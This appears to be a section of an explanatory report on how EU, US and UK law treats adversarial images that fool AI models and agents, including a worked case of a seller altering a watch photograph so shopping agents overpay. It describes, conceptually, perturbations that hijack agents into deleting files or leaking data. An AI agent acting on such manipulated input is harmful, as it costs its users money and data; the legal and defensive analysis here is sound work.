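Article 15 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Adversarial images fit that description, but an amendment published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 postponed the duty until 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain listed areas and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt from the duty unless their design changes significantly.

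The listed areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An assistant that ranks job applicants would therefore need some protection against a doctored photograph in a CV. A shopping agent or general chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 15 does not cover most everyday assistants.

Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks and reduce large-scale risks, but it sets no standard for how accurately a model must read an altered picture. The July amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to give it access to their systems, so the office could in principle examine the commercial encoders that outside researchers can't inspect.

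#### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Organisations that support open-source software must also report, to the extent that they take part in developing a product, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). The Act's technical requirements take effect in December 2027 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

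It is unclear whether these duties cover adversarial images. A demonstration by researchers is not active exploitation, and there is no confirmed case of an attacker using a computed image against an assistant. If that happened, the maker of an agent installed on people's computers would struggle to argue that the weakness was not a vulnerability, especially if the agent had leaked files. The Act may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website.

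The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, but a complete fix may never exist for a model that misreads pictures.

#### The Digital Services Act

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content, and a host that learns of such content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. Article 8 prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post, so the Act does not require hosts to scan all uploads for perturbations.

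Whether an adversarial image is illegal depends on other laws. A picture made to steal data is probably illegal, one that an artist has protected with Glaze is not, and many cases lie in between. Even when an image is illegal, a report establishes that the host knows this only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A report about an adversarial image that looks like an ordinary sunset would have to include test results, and the host might have to repeat the tests. The host could still remove the picture for breaking its own terms.

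#### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer damage must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss.

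A claim under the directive would be against the maker of the assistant, because the picture is not a product. Someone whose agent deleted family photographs after encountering a malicious post would have a plausible case, because an attacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability. A patient harmed by false advice about a medicine would also have suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, but a court would have to decide whether one wrong answer makes an assistant defective. Makers can usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product, but that would be hard to argue about a weakness that researchers described in 2013.

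#### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the uploader and the makers of the assistant are left as the parties who could be held responsible. Federal law makes it a crime to intentionally damage computers by transmitting information or commands, and posting a picture that makes AI agents delete files could qualify.

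Neither the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 nor British product liability law mentions adversarial images. The Act covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer, even if the offender was not targeting a particular one, so it suits a file posted for whichever agent finds it. Product liability law dates from 1987 and was written with physical goods in mind, so it is less clear that a victim could use it against the maker of an assistant.

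### Who should carry the main duty?

The uploader is most to blame if the attack was deliberate, but may be anonymous, abroad or merely reposting someone else's picture. Users can keep approval requests switched on, but they can't see a perturbation. The practical choice is therefore among developers, deployers and hosts, and it is sensible to start by asking which of them could prevent the harm at the least expense.

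When an agent is hijacked, the deployer is usually responsible for fixing the problem, because it can easily withhold permissions that the agent doesn't need. A firm can limit what its agent can do without understanding a vision encoder, so this applies even to the many small deployers that can't inspect the model they use, though some would fail to take even simple precautions.

Deployers can do much less about false answers, since the mistake happens inside the model. Only the developer can retrain it, and one improvement would help every product that uses it. Developers also have the staff and the reporting channels. But no developer knows how to make a model read every altered picture correctly, so a duty to prevent all such mistakes would amount to a ban or a tax. It would be more realistic to require developers to test for these mistakes, publish the results and warn deployers about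 uses the model can't safely support. Few developers do this for computed perturbations today. This duty would work less well for open models, because their developers can publish a warning but can't make anyone read it or stop using an old copy.

Hosts seem best placed to help everyone at once, including people whose assistants run on outdated models. But detectors raise too many false alarms to justify requiring hosts to scan everything, and such a requirement would encourage them to delete harmless pictures. The case for requiring scans is stronger for advertisements and product listings, because the host usually knows who supplied them and earns money from them.

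### One product photograph

Suppose a seller lists a watch for $50 on a marketplace and alters its photograph so that AI models classify it as a luxury watch. A user asks a shopping agent to find the best watch for up to $60. The agent, which runs on another company's model, compares ten listings and buys the watch with the altered photograph. The watch is worth about $30, so the user has lost about $20.

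The user will probably notice nothing, because the watch arrives, works and looks like its photograph. If 2,000 agents make the same purchase, buyers lose $40,000 in total, but no buyer has a reason to hire a lawyer to recover $20.

The deployer could have reduced the risk by making the agent explain its choice when it asked for approval. "I chose this because it appears to be a Rolex" would be plainly suspicious for a $50 item.

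The marketplace can more easily spot the pattern afterwards. If 2% of the people who view the listing buy the watch, but 40% of the agents do, something about the listing affects agents differently. That doesn't prove an attack, because agents may be choosing the watch for its detailed description. The marketplace could photograph the watch again, put the new picture in a copy of the page and run the same agent on both versions. If the agent chooses the watch only on the original page, the original picture is the likely cause.

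Proving that the seller intended this would be harder. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker in this kind of fraud needs a picture that would look routine to a later auditor. The seller could blame a photographer, an editing program or compression. The marketplace can remove the picture, hold back payments to the seller and check the seller's other listings before it settles the question of intent. It should keep the original file and send copies to the deployer and the model's developer, since either may be able to find out whether other products are affected.

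AI and software laws give the buyer little help. A shopping agent is not normally high-risk under the AI Act, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover a $20 loss that is purely financial. The deployer might have to report an actively exploited vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act, if its agent is a covered product and regulators accept that a bad choice of watch is a security matter. That report would go to the authorities and wouldn't get the buyer a refund.

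Consumer law fits better. EU and British rules forbid sellers from misleading consumers into buying something, but this buyer never looked at the photograph, and a person who did would have seen the watch as it is. A court would have to decide whether misleading a consumer's software counts as misleading the consumer.

A simpler remedy is to send the watch back. Buyers in the EU and the UK can usually return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so they could recover most of their money without proving anything about the picture. But they would have to realise within those 14 days that their agent had chosen badly.
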